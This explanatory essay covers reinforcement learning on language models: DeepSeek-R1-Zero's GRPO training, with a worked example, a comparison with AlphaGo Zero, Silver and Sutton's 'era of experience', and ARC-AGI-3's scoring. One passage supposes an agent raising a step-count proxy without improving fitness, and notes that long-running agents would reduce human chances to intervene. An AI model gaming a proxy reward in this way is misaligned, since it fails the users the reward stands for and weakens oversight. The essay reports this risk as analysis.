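When companies first used reinforcement learning on language models, they based the rewards on human ratings. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a clear example of training without human ratings. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, appeared in *Nature* that September.

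The experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a language model that had only been pretrained. The training program gave it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks. The model wrote several answers to each problem, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigned, so that the answers differed. Each answer contained reasoning followed by a result. Ordinary software compared the result with the known answer or ran the code. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that the model was also rewarded for following a set format.

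Training then makes the tokens in the better answers more likely. PPO uses a value function to decide whether an action went better than expected. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the answers with one another instead:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem, two of them right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a right answer gets the same 1.73, even in mistaken steps that didn't make the final answer wrong. As with AlphaGo's moves, these errors in assigning credit tend to even out over many problems.

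If all eight answers are wrong, the group contains nothing to learn from. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will get at least one of eight answers right about a third of the time, which is enough to start learning. A network with random weights would write random tokens and almost never solve anything, whereas a game of Go produces a winner even when both players move at random.

| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
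|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights and the rules of Go | Language model pretrained on human text |
| Practice material | Positions from its own games | Problems with checkable answers |
| Teacher | Tree search, with a target for every move | None beyond its own better answers |
| Reward | Win or loss under the rules | Automatic checks of the result and format |
| Search | 1,600 simulations before each move | None, but it writes out its reasoning before it answers |

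Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the AlphaGo team, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that AlphaGo Zero started from "completely random behavior". R1-Zero did not, and the "zero" in its name refers to the lack of human-written reasoning to imitate. Its training looks more like that of the original AlphaGo, whose policy network first imitated people and then learned from wins and losses, giving every move in a game the same credit.

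*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well but produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages. This is unsurprising, because a check on the final result gives no reward for clear writing. To produce the public model, R1, the team added several thousand examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. They then trained it on about 800,000 selected examples, including tasks other than reasoning, and finished with rewards from a network that predicts which answers people prefer. The public model therefore relied on human data or judgement well beyond pretraining.

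### The "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton published their essay three months after DeepSeek's paper. *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) describes it as an excerpt from a forthcoming MIT Press book. Silver and Sutton argue that imitation can make an AI competent but probably cannot make it superhuman in many important fields, and that high-quality human data is running out. They conclude that stronger agents must produce their own data. Their main example is the mathematics system AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

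They expect future agents to keep learning for months or years, whereas today's chatbots carry little from one conversation to the next. Agents would also act through software and instruments, and might reason in ways that human language does not capture. Most importantly, their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions. An expert who only reads a cake recipe can reward only what they already recognise as good, but a person who eats the cake can report how it tasted. For a vaguer goal such as getting fitter, a network would combine measurements like heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the network would be adjusted over time based on the user's satisfaction.

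Silver and Sutton's proposal has no experiment behind it. AlphaProof and DeepSeek's model both worked on problems where a computer can check the answer, but a step count is only a proxy for fitness, and an agent could raise it without making anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct such errors gradually, but they don't guarantee it. They also acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene with agents that act alone for long periods, and that reasoning unlike a person's would be harder to interpret. They think the time needed for experiments in the physical world would naturally limit the pace of progress.

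Both men have since started companies. Silver was still DeepMind's vice-president for reinforcement learning in August 2025, according to IT Brew (2025), and later left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The two call synthetic data, training material that AI models generate, "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

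Google DeepMind has combined learning from scratch with learning from human data. Hassabis wrote in March 2026 that AlphaProof joins language models to AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. He described the version of Gemini that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad as using "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", and said the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He was specific about AlphaProof but didn't name the techniques used in Gemini, and he was writing for an anniversary.

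### Which fields have a checker?

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of general reasoning, takes a narrower view of what reinforcement learning on language models can do. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if the pretrained model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check answers. Otherwise, a company has to collect the knowledge or build the checker, which is expensive. In Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, Laskin, of the AI company Reflection AI, likewise contrasts real-world tasks with games that have clear rewards.

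If they are right, engineers again face Universe's problem in a milder form. They no longer need a separate network for each task, but they still need a reliable way to score results in each field.

### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation's latest test consists of games similar to those DQN played, but the same model has to play all of them without practice. Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours, and the player has at most seven kinds of action. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, over at least six levels that build on one another. Human testers could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

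The score also measures how efficiently the player learns. According to *Schema* (2026), each completed level counts in proportion to its number, multiplied by (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the agent's. The multiplier cannot exceed 1.15, and the total cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose an agent finishes the first four of six levels with twice as many actions as the human baseline. It scores

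(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 0.25 / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 12%.

With the same number of actions as the baseline, it would score 48%.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) found that simple strategies such as repeating one action could get through every public game, and concluded that only the private games are a real test. The foundation's designers accept lucky wins on the first level, which serves as a tutorial, but require that a million random steps not be enough to beat later levels. Even with that requirement, results on the private games are more informative than results on the public ones.

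The test measures whether one system can handle unfamiliar games, the ability OpenAI wanted from Universe. A language model plays them using what it learned from human text, and its score counts only its actions, not the computing it uses to choose them.

A high score could also come from training on similar games. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's researchers say they believe this happened with earlier versions of the test, deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's colour numbering while solving one of those puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

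The same researchers wrote that reasoning models had "limited ability to cover novel domains". The scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 were good evidence for this in March 2026, but only for the models of that date. The test cannot settle the researchers' point about checkable answers, because its games report exactly when the player has completed a level.
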